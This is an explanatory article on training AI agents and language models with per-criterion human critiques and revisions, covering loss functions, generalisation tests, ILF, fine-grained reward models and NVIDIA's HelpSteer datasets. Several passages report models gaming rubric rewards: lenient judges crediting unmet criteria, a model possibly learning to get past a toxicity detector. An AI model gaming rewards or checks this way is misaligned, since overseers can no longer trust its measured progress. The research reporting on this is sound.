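# Training AI agents on human critiques tied to criteria, and whether the training carries over to new tasks

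## What a per-criterion critique is, and what it means for training on it to generalise

Training on human critiques is a family of methods for improving AI systems with written comments on their work. A person judges a system's output against a rubric, which is a list of separate requirements called criteria. Under each criterion, the person writes a critique explaining what is wrong, and they often supply a corrected version, called a revision. Developers then use these records to change the system so that its next attempt needs less correcting. People who work on these methods study how to get the content of a critique into a model without losing most of it, and whether the model then does better on work that nobody critiqued.

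A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and writes by drawing one token after another. An agent is a language model that works over several steps, using software tools or talking to a user. Its full sequence of observations and actions on one task is a trajectory. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its token probabilities, and fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply target texts and train the model to make them more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model under training the policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$,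 the probability of output $y$ given input $x$ under parameters $\theta$.

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, defines human feedback as any function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns feedback. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is such a function with two possible values. With $d$ criteria, the function returns $d$ items, each a number or a text. The survey also describes a common trade-off, in which simple formats are easier to collect and train on but contain less information about what to fix.

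### One record, five training signals

In this invented record, a customer asks an airline's service agent to cancel a €400 economy ticket. Under the fare rules, the airline keeps €100, and the customer must confirm their bank details by 14 June or lose the refund. The agent looks up the rules, refunds €400 and says goodbye. A reviewer fills in the following.

| Criterion | Met? | Critique |
|---|---|---|
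| Checked the fare rules | Yes | |
| Refunded the right amount | No | "The rules keep back €100 on this fare. Refund €300, not €400." |
| Told the customer the deadline | No | "You never mentioned that bank details are due by 14 June." |

The reviewer also writes a revision, which does the same lookup, refunds €300, and sends a message giving the amount and the date. Researchers use similar settings. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, has an airline domain in which some rules vary with cabin class and membership tier. The airline policy in its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), requires the agent to list the details of a booking change and get an explicit yes before making it.

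Let $x$ be the customer's request, $y$ what the agent did from the lookup to the goodbye, $y^+$ the revision and $c$ the critiques. The most direct use of the record is to treat the revision as a target for supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{revision}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})$$

Here $y^+_t$ is the revision's token at position $t$ and $y^+_{<t}$ is everything before it. Reducing this loss raises the probability of each token of the corrected answer, including the right amount and the deadline. The loss leaves out the original attempt, the critiques and the scores. It also weights all tokens equally, so a token in a greeting counts as much as one in the "300", and no term links the €300 to a fee on this particular fare. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rank training methods by how much of a critique they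 retain, from the full text down to a single number, and note that early studies used only the revision as the target.

The faulty attempt becomes useful again if training sets it against the revision as a preference pair. The standard loss comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

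The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to that copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update makes the revision more likely relative to the original, with the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Because the two versions begin with the same lookup, the terms for those tokens cancel and learning starts where the agent went wrong, which is an advantage over training on the revision alone. But the pair doesn't record why the reviewer preferred the revision, so if the revision is also longer or more polite, training pushes towards length and politeness too.

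Preference pairs don't require a human editor. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) start from one sentence of feedback, prompt the model to revise its own answers to follow it, and treat each revised answer as the preferred one.

Reinforcement learning needs a number, and the usual way to get one from a rubric is a weighted sum. In the version of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$ and a verdict $z_j$, which is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

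$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With equal weights, the airline agent earns $(1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3$. Marking an answer right or wrong is the same formula with one criterion. This signal scales well because a judge model (a language model prompted to decide whether an output meets a criterion) can supply the verdicts for millions of new attempts. But the score leaves out the critiques and the revision, and it doesn't show which criteria failed. An agent that guesses the right refund without opening the fare rules, and never mentions the deadline, also earns 1/3. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that, as a result, a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones.

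Unequal weights only partly solve this problem. If three criteria have weights of 1, 2 and 4, each of the eight possible patterns of verdicts produces a different total, so a person could work out the verdicts from the total. The training algorithm does not do this. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) explains that the optimiser receives the total but no separate gradient for each criterion.

The loss is easiest to see in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that most of this work uses. The model makes several attempts at the same task. In the simplest version, each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, and the algorithm applies that one number to every token of the attempt. Suppose the group has two attempts, the agent's original and the lucky guess. Both have a reward of 1/3, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing.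 *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the advantage splits exactly into one share per criterion. The original attempt has a share of $+1/6$ for checking the rules and $-1/6$ for the refund, which cancel when summed. The CoCA method keeps the shares separate and assigns each one mostly to the tokens whose probabilities shift when the criterion is in the prompt. On medical and scientific questions, it beat the ordinary weighted sum by 4.2% on average.

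A judge that compares two whole answers and names a winner has a similar weakness. In an informal analysis, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) estimates that with $K$ equally weighted criteria, one overall verdict gives on the order of $1/K^2$ as much information about a given criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. For the airline rubric, that is roughly a ninth.

The critique itself can also be the text that the model learns to produce. The model receives the request and its own faulty attempt, and training raises the probability of the reviewer's comment:

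$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t})$$

Every word of the critique now contributes to the loss, including the reason for the €300, while the revision goes unused. The model might therefore learn to criticise refunds without getting better at making them. Its actions can improve only indirectly, through the parameters it uses for both tasks. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found such an improvement when they added this loss to ordinary reinforcement learning for a model with 8 billion parameters, using critiques written by a much larger model. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, first-attempt accuracy reached 88%, compared with 37% for training on reward alone.

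Finally, the critique can go into the prompt of a second copy of the model. Researchers call this copy the self-teacher and the model without the critique the student. The student learns to predict, with no critique in view, what the self-teacher predicts with it. In the form that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use, the self-teacher writes nothing new. It recomputes the probabilities of the attempt that already exists:

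$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})]\big)$$

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and "sg" (stop gradient) means that training updates only the student. Suppose the student gave the token "400" a probability of 0.6 and the self-teacher, with the critique in its prompt, gives it 0.05. The logarithm of the ratio is about $-2.5$, which pushes the student strongly away from that token. The two copies hardly differ on the fare lookup, so training leaves the probabilities of those tokens almost unchanged. Hübotter and colleagues show the same effect in a small coding example, where a model wrote a function returning the numbers from 1 to $n$ and the feedback was "Don't include n". The two copies differed on only a few tokens. No other use of the record applies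 a critique to an output in such fine detail. In Song and colleagues' variant, the model writes a new attempt after reading the critique, and training then makes that attempt more likely when the critique is absent.

This discards the verdict, because the loss measures agreement with the self-teacher and never checks whether the output meets any criterion. The evidence on whether that matters is mixed. Hübotter and colleagues used error messages from failed programs as feedback and reached 48.8% on competitive programming problems, against 41.2% for GRPO. When Zhu and colleagues gave the self-teacher a rubric, the average score over seven benchmarks fell from 55.3% before training to 50.4%, while training on the plain weighted sum raised it to 60.3%. They prove that a self-teacher can give better answers overall and still train the student in the wrong direction on particular tokens.

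Part of the explanation is probably that a rubric lists what any good answer needs, whereas a critique, such as an error message or a reviewer's comment, is about a specific attempt. Consistent with this, *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) found that a model-written critique that followed the student's reasoning step by step worked better as the self-teacher's context than a reference solution, by 5.27 points. The reference solution put pressure on every token, including those in correct steps, because a different derivation uses different words.

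### How far the training reaches

If a model improves on the same cancellation it trained on, that is very little evidence that the training generalises. The least demanding useful test uses new prompts for the same task, such as another passenger cancelling an economy ticket with a different price and date. A new-task test keeps the same airline, rules and tools but asks for something absent from training, such as a baggage claim. A new-domain test changes the environment, subject or format of the task, such as by moving the agent to a telephone company with its own tools and policies.

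*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) formalises part of this. An in-domain test splits $\mathcal{T}_i$, the set of tasks in environment $i$, into two parts with no task in common, and the agent trains on one and is tested on the other. In a cross-domain test, no environment is used for both training and testing. The in-domain definition covers both a new passenger and a baggage claim, so a paper that reports success on "held-out tasks" may mean either. Liu and colleagues even count a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as in-domain. They also remark that much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from in-domain tests.

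Training can improve an agent a lot on harder tasks in the same environment but little in other environments. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one of five text environments at a time, including a web shop, a simulated household and a grid world, and tested them in all five. The reward came from the environment, without critiques. A model with 7 billion parameters that trained only on easy shopping tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5% on hard ones. Averaged over the five training runs, the same model gained about 41 points in the environment it had trained in, but only between 3 and 4 points in the others. Training in the grid world cut its web shop score from 28.6 to 10.3.

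Text feedback may also follow this pattern. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the fresh-attempt variant of self-teaching raised story-writing scores from 6.83 out of 10 with reward alone to 8.80. On a wider set of writing tasks, the same trained model scored 6.71 against 5.92, so it still improved on kinds of writing absent from training, but by less than half as much.

The user can also change while the tasks stay the same. Developers usually train service agents against a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer and tends to state everything clearly. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, blanked out about 40% of the sentences in such a user's replies. The success rate of an agent trained with the clear user fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on retail tasks. The untrained model's rate also fell, from 46.7% to 32.0%, so training still helped after the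 change of user. Reporting only the trained agent's 12.7-point fall would wrongly suggest that training had failed to transfer. *MIMESIS* (2026) separates the two kinds of shift by testing agents in five environments from training and three new ones, with nine user models not used in training. Replacing GPT-5.5 with a purpose-built user simulator during training improved the agents' overall score with all nine.

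When a judge model supplies the reward, testing with a different judge is a further shift, and it can show that part of the measured gain was not real. A lenient judge might accept "please send your details soon" as telling the customer the deadline, and the agent would learn to write that. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and had three stronger models check the results. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met, all three rejected 39% early in training and 65% later. A test that used the training judge would count all of these rejected criteria as progress.

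All these tests check for improvement that doesn't carry over far enough. The opposite failure is over-generalisation, where the model applies feedback in situations it was not meant for. After enough training on "Refund €300, not €400", the airline agent might hold back €100 from a customer whose ticket is fully refundable. To check for this, Stephan and colleagues sort test prompts by whether they are in scope, near scope or out of scope. If the feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with code only, a request for a Python queue class is in scope, a question about good C++ libraries for trees is near scope, and a question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope. Near-scope prompts resemble the cases that the feedback covers, but the model should answer them as before. The fully refundable ticket is near scope for the airline agent, so an evaluation made up only of economy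 cancellations would miss the error and mark all the agent's refunds as correct.

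## Early experiments on summaries and long answers, 2022 to 2023

In 2022, developers who trained language models on human judgement mostly used comparisons. A person picked the better of two outputs, and a reward model, which judges outputs in place of a person, learned to predict the choice. Comparisons are quick to make but don't record the reasons for a choice, which two research groups wanted to capture. One group collected written critiques, and the other had people mark the faulty parts of an answer and label the type of fault.

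### Imitation learning from language feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, worked on short summaries of Reddit posts. Their method, which they later named imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), has five steps:

1. A model summarises a post.
2. A person reads the post and the summary and writes a critique.
3. A model receives the post, the summary and the critique, and writes several revisions.
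4. A scoring function picks the revision that makes best use of the critique.
5. Fine-tuning trains a model to write that revision from the post alone.

The last step leaves out the critique, so the model has to learn to do on its first attempt what previously took a correction. In one example, a woman posted that she suspected her boyfriend had lied about visiting an old flame. The model's first summary included only her question about whether to confront her "committed" boyfriend. The critic asked for "committed" to be removed because the post didn't stress it, and listed missing facts, including that he had already denied the visit and had lied to her before. The chosen revision dropped the word and added both facts.

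The following year, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, repeated the experiment with many more critiques and gave a derivation for steps 4 and 5. Let $R(x, y')$ be the quality of a summary $y'$ of post $x$. Ideally the model would match a distribution in which better summaries are exponentially more likely:

$$p^*(y' \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(x, y')\big)$$

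Nobody can sample from $p^*$ directly. The method samples $N$ revisions instead and gives each one a weight to correct for the difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p^*(y'_i \mid x)}{q(y'_i \mid x)} \log \pi_\theta(y'_i \mid x)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the whole process of drafting, critiquing and revising produces $y'_i$. It is impossible to compute because it depends on every critique that a person might have written. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that $q$ is the same for all the revisions, reasoning that good critiques make them all good. The weights then depend only on $R$, and $\beta$ sets how much more weight a higher-scoring revision gets. If two revisions score 0.9 and 0.8, the better one gets 2.7 times the weight at $\beta = 10$ and about 22,000 times the weight at $\beta = 100$. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the best revision gets all the weight,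 however close the other scores are, and the method becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on one revision per post.

The method can work only if the model can follow a critique. To test this, the researchers generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words and told models to remove up to three named words and leave the rest alone. An output counted only if it matched the target exactly. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded in 38.5% of cases. The version with 6.7 billion succeeded in 8% to 9%, and the smaller ones in 1% to 2%. Exact matching is strict, but even the best model failed most of the time at a very simple edit. The researchers used only the largest models from then on.

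For the 2022 experiment, two of the researchers wrote 100 critiques. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, wrote 20 revisions for each critique, and the scoring function selected the revision whose text embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) was closest to the critique's. Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected revisions, then compared its summaries of 100 new posts with the Reddit users' own summaries. The model's summaries were preferred to the users' 51% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The standard error was 5 points and one of the researchers did the judging, so the result is weak evidence that 100 critiques can train a model to summarize as well as people do.

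The 2023 experiment used 5,000 critiques from 31 annotators hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI. For each post, an annotator compared two summaries, wrote a critique of the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. The comparison took 62 seconds on average, the critique 183 and the ideal summary 196, so writing a critique saved very little time over writing a summary from scratch. Data collection and human evaluation together cost $40,000. The annotators also labelled each critique with a category defined by the researchers. Of the critiques, 77% concerned coverage of the post, 16% accuracy and 5% coherence. The prompt for revisions did not include these labels, so the criteria had no direct role in training.

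The result with 100 critiques did not hold up. GPT-3 trained on 100 of the new critiques beat the annotators' summaries 19.6% of the time. That was no better than GPT-3 trained on unrevised summaries, and worse than InstructGPT with no further training. The annotators' summaries were a harder standard, since evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' own in 72% of cases, but that doesn't explain why the model did worse than InstructGPT. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the critiques were responsible. Their own critiques in 2022 described what a better summary should contain, while the hired annotators' critiques were more varied.

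The scoring function also failed on this new, more varied data, where the revision closest to the critique beat a random one only 48% of the time. The researchers instead asked InstructGPT whether each revision incorporated the feedback and used its probability of answering yes as the score. This method beat a random choice 56% of the time, but choosing the longest revision did so 65% of the time. Longer revisions may well have been better, since most critiques were about missing information, but the model may also have learned to write longer summaries more than it learned anything specific from the critiques.

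The method did better with all 5,000 critiques. The table shows how often evaluators preferred each system's summary to the annotator's in two separate evaluations. The standard errors are just under 2 points.

| System | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 22.5% | |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on unrevised summaries | 27.3% | |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on annotators' summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
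| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned to write a critique, then a revision | | 26.1% |
| InstructGPT, best of 64 by reward model | | 45.1% |
| ILF model, best of 64 by reward model | | 50.8% |

ILF's lead over training on the annotators' summaries is within the margin of error. Even a tie is surprising, because the annotators' summaries were much better than the revisions: they beat the first drafts 83% of the time, compared with 69% for the revisions. A likely reason is that the revisions were easier for GPT-3 to imitate, since it already gave them a higher probability than the annotators' summaries.

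Training on preferences did better than ILF alone. The researchers trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on the annotators' comparisons, had InstructGPT write 64 summaries of each post, and kept the one with the highest score. These summaries won 45.1% of the time, and the comparisons took a third as long to collect as critiques. The test was uneven because the preference method needs 64 summaries for every post and started from InstructGPT, which OpenAI didn't allow customers to fine-tune, so ILF had to start from plain GPT-3. Using the same reward model to choose among 64 summaries from the ILF model raised the win rate to 50.8%, which suggests that the critiques contained information missing from the comparisons. But the researchers didn't apply the reward model to GPT-3 fine-tuned on unrevised summaries, so it's hard to say how much of the extra 5.7 points came from the critiques.

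A separate check measured how much the critiques improved the revisions. When InstructGPT revised its summaries without a critique, evaluators preferred the revision to the first draft 59% of the time. This rose to 64% with a critique, and to 69% when the best of five revisions was picked. Revisions written without the critique fixed the main problem it raised in 31% of cases, compared with 57% for the chosen revisions. The critiques clearly had an effect, but more than four in ten of the revisions used for training still didn't fix the annotator's main criticism.

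Repeating the loop gave mixed results. The researchers ran three rounds, each with 100 new critiques of the latest model's summaries. The resulting model tied (50.9%) with one trained on 300 critiques from the first round. Retraining GPT-3 from the start on revisions from all three rounds raised the win rate to 55.6%, and the researchers suspect that the model trained in stages had lost some of what it learned in earlier rounds.

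Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, applied the method to short Python problems, where running a program's tests can replace the scoring function. Their model, with 6.1 billion parameters, was too weak to follow critiques reliably, so they first fine-tuned a copy on 44 human critiques and corrections. This copy then revised other faulty programs using further human critiques, and the researchers trained the original model on 78 revisions that passed the tests. After training, the model solved 36% of problems at the first attempt, up from 26%. Training on human-written corrections of the same programs gave 33%, and training on the benchmark's own solutions gave 22%.

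When InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the revisions, the model reached at most 25%. Chen and colleagues found InstructGPT's critiques less accurate and less relevant than the human ones, although the comparison changes the reviser as well as the critic. They expected the gap to narrow as models improved. Each human critique of code, with its correction, cost $23 and took 27 minutes.

Later researchers kept the idea of training without the critique in view. Song and colleagues found evidence for it when they used ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, with the critique visible before the second. The second attempt improved, but the first hardly did. They stopped training only on good revisions. In their analysis, ILF's fine-tuning is a special case in which a successful revision has a weight of 1 and a failed one a weight of 0, so the model learns nothing from failures.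 Their own method subtracts the average reward of the first attempts from each revision's reward. If 40% of first attempts succeed, a successful revision gets a weight of $+0.6$ and a failed one $-0.4$, which pushes the model away from the failure. This worked better in their experiments.

Many later methods also stopped using human critics. As early as 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI trained a dialogue assistant on revisions that followed model-written critiques. The self-distillation that Kara and Ersoy study does not use a separate reviser either, because the model is its own teacher.

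### A reward model for each type of error

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used human feedback to build rewards instead of revisions. Their model, T5-large, answered ambiguous factual questions using Wikipedia passages supplied with each one. They first fine-tuned it on 1,000 human-written answers, then had 15 crowdworkers mark the errors in its answers to about 3,350 other questions.

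The researchers defined three types of error. Workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, then false or unsupported statements, and then noted whether the answer as a whole left out important information. Each mark is a very short critique made up of a location and a label. The workers also wrote a corrected version of each answer, but the researchers did not use these as training targets for the policy.

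Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance model scores each part of a sentence, the factuality model each sentence, and the completeness model the whole answer. The reward for the token at position $t$ is:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[t = T^k_j]\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

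$R_k(x, y, j)$ is the score from reward model $k$ for segment $j$ of the answer, and $w_k$ is that model's weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[t = T^k_j]$ is 1 at the last token of the segment and 0 elsewhere, so each score counts only at the end of its segment. The relevance and factuality models give $+1$ to a segment without an error and $-1$ to a segment with one. The last term penalises the policy for moving away from the initial model, $\pi_{\text{init}}$, which helps keep the text fluent.

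The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. In the paper's example, the model is asked whether water boils quicker at high altitude. Its first sentence wrongly claims that boiling takes longer there, and scores $+0.3$ for relevance and $-0.5$ for factuality. The second sentence correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, and scores $+0.3$ for relevance and $+0.5$ for factuality. The answer as a whole scores another $+0.3$ for completeness. A single overall reward would score both sentences together.

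A second experiment isolates the effect of this placement. The task was to continue web text without becoming toxic, and the reward came from Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector. One version of the training scored the finished text $y$ as $1 - P(y)$, where $P$ is its toxicity. The other gave each sentence a reward equal to the drop in toxicity it caused, and these rewards add up to almost the same thing:

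$$\sum_j \big[P(y_{<j}) - P(y_{\le j})\big] = P(\varnothing) - P(y)$$

Here $y_{\le j}$ is the text up to and including sentence $j$, and $P(\varnothing)$ is the toxicity before the model has written anything. $P(\varnothing)$ is constant, so the two versions differ only in when the model receives the reward. Wu and colleagues generated four continuations for each prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one across prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the reward per sentence. Perspective supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so in either version some of the drop could come from the model learning to get past the detector.

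Workers spent around 6 minutes per question and earned $1.65 on average, whether they marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers in pairs. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. Two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed in 83% of cases on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant, in 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and in 85% on whether an answer was complete. Some of this agreement is chance. Workers judged 75% of answers incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree on completeness about 63% of the time.

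Specific judgements were also easier for a model to learn. Given two answers, the completeness model picked, 71% of the time, the one that workers considered more complete. A reward model trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer only 57% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Wu and colleagues then trained one policy with the three reward models and another with the overall reward. By the reward models' own scores, 81.6% of the first policy's sentences were free of factual errors, compared with 78.1% for the second and 74.9% before reinforcement learning. Human evaluators also found fewer factual errors with the three reward models. Training with the overall reward increased irrelevant and repetitive text, while training with the three reward models avoided this increase. In 200 comparisons of general quality, evaluators preferred the policy trained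 with three reward models 61 times (30.5%) and the other 49 times (24.5%), with ties in the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance. The results are good evidence that separate rewards reduced the specific errors they targeted, but only weak evidence that people liked the answers more overall.

Separate rewards also let developers choose what kind of answer they want. Wu and colleagues changed only the weight on relevance and trained the policy again each time:

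| Weight on relevance | Segments judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

The weights on the criteria determine how much of one is given up for another. A higher weight on relevance makes the model answer directly and leave out background. Much of that background is true and comes straight from the passages, so removing it lowers the scores for factuality and completeness. When the researchers removed the relevance model, answers became 76% longer and filled up with copied text. Without the factuality model, the policy gave short, direct answers but made up more of their content.

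*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) also uses marked spans, but no reward models. Annotators marked what they liked and disliked in 277 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, and ticked boxes to give reasons. The model then rewrote its answer one disliked span at a time, and each new version was paired with the previous one as the preferred answer. This combines Wu and colleagues' marking with ILF's model-written revisions. The full procedure took annotators only 9% longer than ranking two answers.

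In human evaluation, training on these pairs gave an Elo rating (a score calculated from wins and losses) of 1634, compared with 1465 for training on ordinary rankings and 1383 for the original model. Fine-tuning on the final rewrites alone, which is close to what ILF does, didn't help, with a rating of 1377. With so few examples, the improvement seems to have come from the contrast between the faulty and corrected versions. But because the versions differed so little, the usual preference loss sometimes caused the model to break down, and CH-Wang and colleagues had to use a variant.

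Other projects changed different parts of these two designs. HelpSteer3, a large dataset, went back to having human editors write the revisions. Work on agents replaced reward models for fixed error types with checklists that a judge model applies. This avoids one of the main drawbacks that Wu and colleagues identify, which is the need to define new error types and train new reward models for every task.

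### How close the test data were to the training data

All three experiments tested models on the task they were trained for, using new examples from the same dataset as the training examples. The larger ILF experiment used 698 test posts from the same Reddit collection as its 5,000 training posts, with the same length limit on summaries. Wu and colleagues tested on 948 questions from the same question-answering dataset as their training questions, with passages in the same format. The Python experiment used 100 problems from the benchmark that also supplied its training problems.

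The results show that feedback on some posts or questions can improve a model's output on others like them. They can't show whether a model that learned to include missing facts in Reddit summaries would also write fuller summaries of medical reports, or whether one penalised for false statements about Wikipedia passages would be more truthful without passages to copy. Neither group tested whether the feedback had harmed the models on unrelated tasks.

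Some evidence suggests that the reward models did not carry over well. Scheurer and colleagues compared their annotators' preferences with those from an older study that used the same Reddit collection. A reward model trained on 5,000 of their own comparisons predicted their annotators' choices 73.4% of the time, while one trained on 90,000 of the older comparisons was right 68.6% of the time. On the older study's test set, the first model scored 61.9% and the second 69.3%. The task was the same in both studies, but the change in annotators and in the summaries they judged mattered more than having 18 times as much data.

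Wu and colleagues avoided a similar problem when they compared their model with ChatGPT. Their reward models were trained on errors by T5-large and might not detect those of a different model, so they inspected ChatGPT's answers by hand. Chen and colleagues stated that ILF needs new critiques for each combination of model and task. They thought training on one dataset might also help with similar tasks, but left that for future work.

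## HelpSteer3, a large dataset of human critiques and human edits

The experiments of 2022 and 2023 each covered one narrow task, and the largest used 5,000 critiques. HelpSteer3, which the chip company NVIDIA released in March 2025, contains critiques of 81,642 responses to many kinds of chatbot requests, along with 14,461 responses that other people edited to follow the critiques. NVIDIA used this data differently from ILF, training one model to write critiques and another to edit responses to follow them. It then ran both on a third model's answers, without changing that model's parameters.

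### From ratings to written critiques

NVIDIA's first dataset of this kind, *HelpSteer* (2023), had ratings but no critiques. Wang, Dong and colleagues had about 200 annotators in the United States rate responses from 0 to 4 on five fixed attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The finished dataset had 37,120 rated responses. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, and only about 0.25 with verbosity and with complexity. Training with the ratings in the prompt also gave some control over the model's answers. Asking for higher verbosity raised their average length from 422 to 1,125 characters.

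But a correctness score of 2 doesn't show which statement is wrong, so it is little help in finding the mistakes in a response of several thousand words. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for collecting written critiques.

The prompts came from real conversations that users had shared. For each prompt, two models from a pool of about 17 each wrote a response. NVIDIA recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries through two contractors, Scale AI and Translated. Science and coding tasks went to people with a relevant degree or work experience. Three to five people critiqued each response, and the rules banned them from using language models.

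Every critique opened with a set phrase calling the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. The critic then explained this rating in 50 to 250 words. The average critique had 438 characters, or roughly 70 words, near the short end of that range. Critics could otherwise write about anything, but NVIDIA encouraged them to consider whether code had enough comments and followed a style guide, and whether responses in non-English tasks were in the language the user expected.

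A separate group of editors rewrote responses using the critiques. The researchers left out responses that most critics had called perfectly helpful, because they had nothing to fix, and those most had called not helpful, because they needed rewriting from scratch. Edited code was 782 characters longer on average, probably because editors added comments and explanations and handled more cases. In the other subjects, the average length changed by less than 100 characters.

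### Mistaken critics and editors who ignored them

When one critic's verdict was far from the others, that critic was usually wrong. For example, if four critics found a response perfectly helpful and a fifth found it slightly helpful, the fifth had often misunderstood the task. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only the three critics whose verdicts agreed most, and dropped the task if those three still disagreed too much.

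This filter compares only the verdicts, not the text that follows them, so a false critique can get through. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the page that accompanies the data, gives the example of a user who wanted a JavaScript program to encrypt a sentence. The program had to reverse the order of the words, reverse the letters in each word, and insert each word's first letter between its other letters. The dataset includes three critiques of the response. One called the response mostly helpful and the code fully correct. Another called it partially helpful because it inserted the first letter of the reversed word. The third called it slightly helpful and said it didn't reverse anything or enforce the 20-word limit, but the program does reverse both the words and the letters, and it rejects longer inputs.

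The same project also collected direct comparisons of the two responses to each prompt, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Agreement on these comparisons was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is very high, but the researchers calculated it after removing the outliers, and it measures agreement on which response people preferred, not whether their reasons were true.

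Another problem was that many early edits followed the editor's own opinion instead of the critiques. NVIDIA says it had not clearly told its contractor that editors must follow the critiques. Wang and colleagues add that the editors often disagreed with the critics, and that the critics were right much more often. They suspect this was because an editor who accepts a serious criticism has to do more work, while a critic loses nothing by making one. Consistent with this, the bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the later, corrected edits lengthened them by 33.

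In one case, the critics of a list about destination weddings made only one concrete complaint, that the item on "unique experiences" was unnecessary. The good edit removed only that item. The bad edit also removed an item on the local economy and added advice about vendor prices and legal paperwork.

The label "good" means only that the edit followed the critiques. In another example, a chatbot told a user that Power Gum was a chewing gum made by a company called Power Gum LLC, and the user replied "No". One critic pointed out that Power Gum is a fishing accessory. The edit labelled good adds the fishing product but repeats the claim about the chewing gum company. The edit labelled bad may well be the better answer, since it apologises for not knowing the maker and suggests an internet search.

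One way to avoid the problem is to let the critic check the result. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained experts critiqued video captions and a model rewrote them. If the new caption was still wrong, the expert revised the critique and the model tried again.

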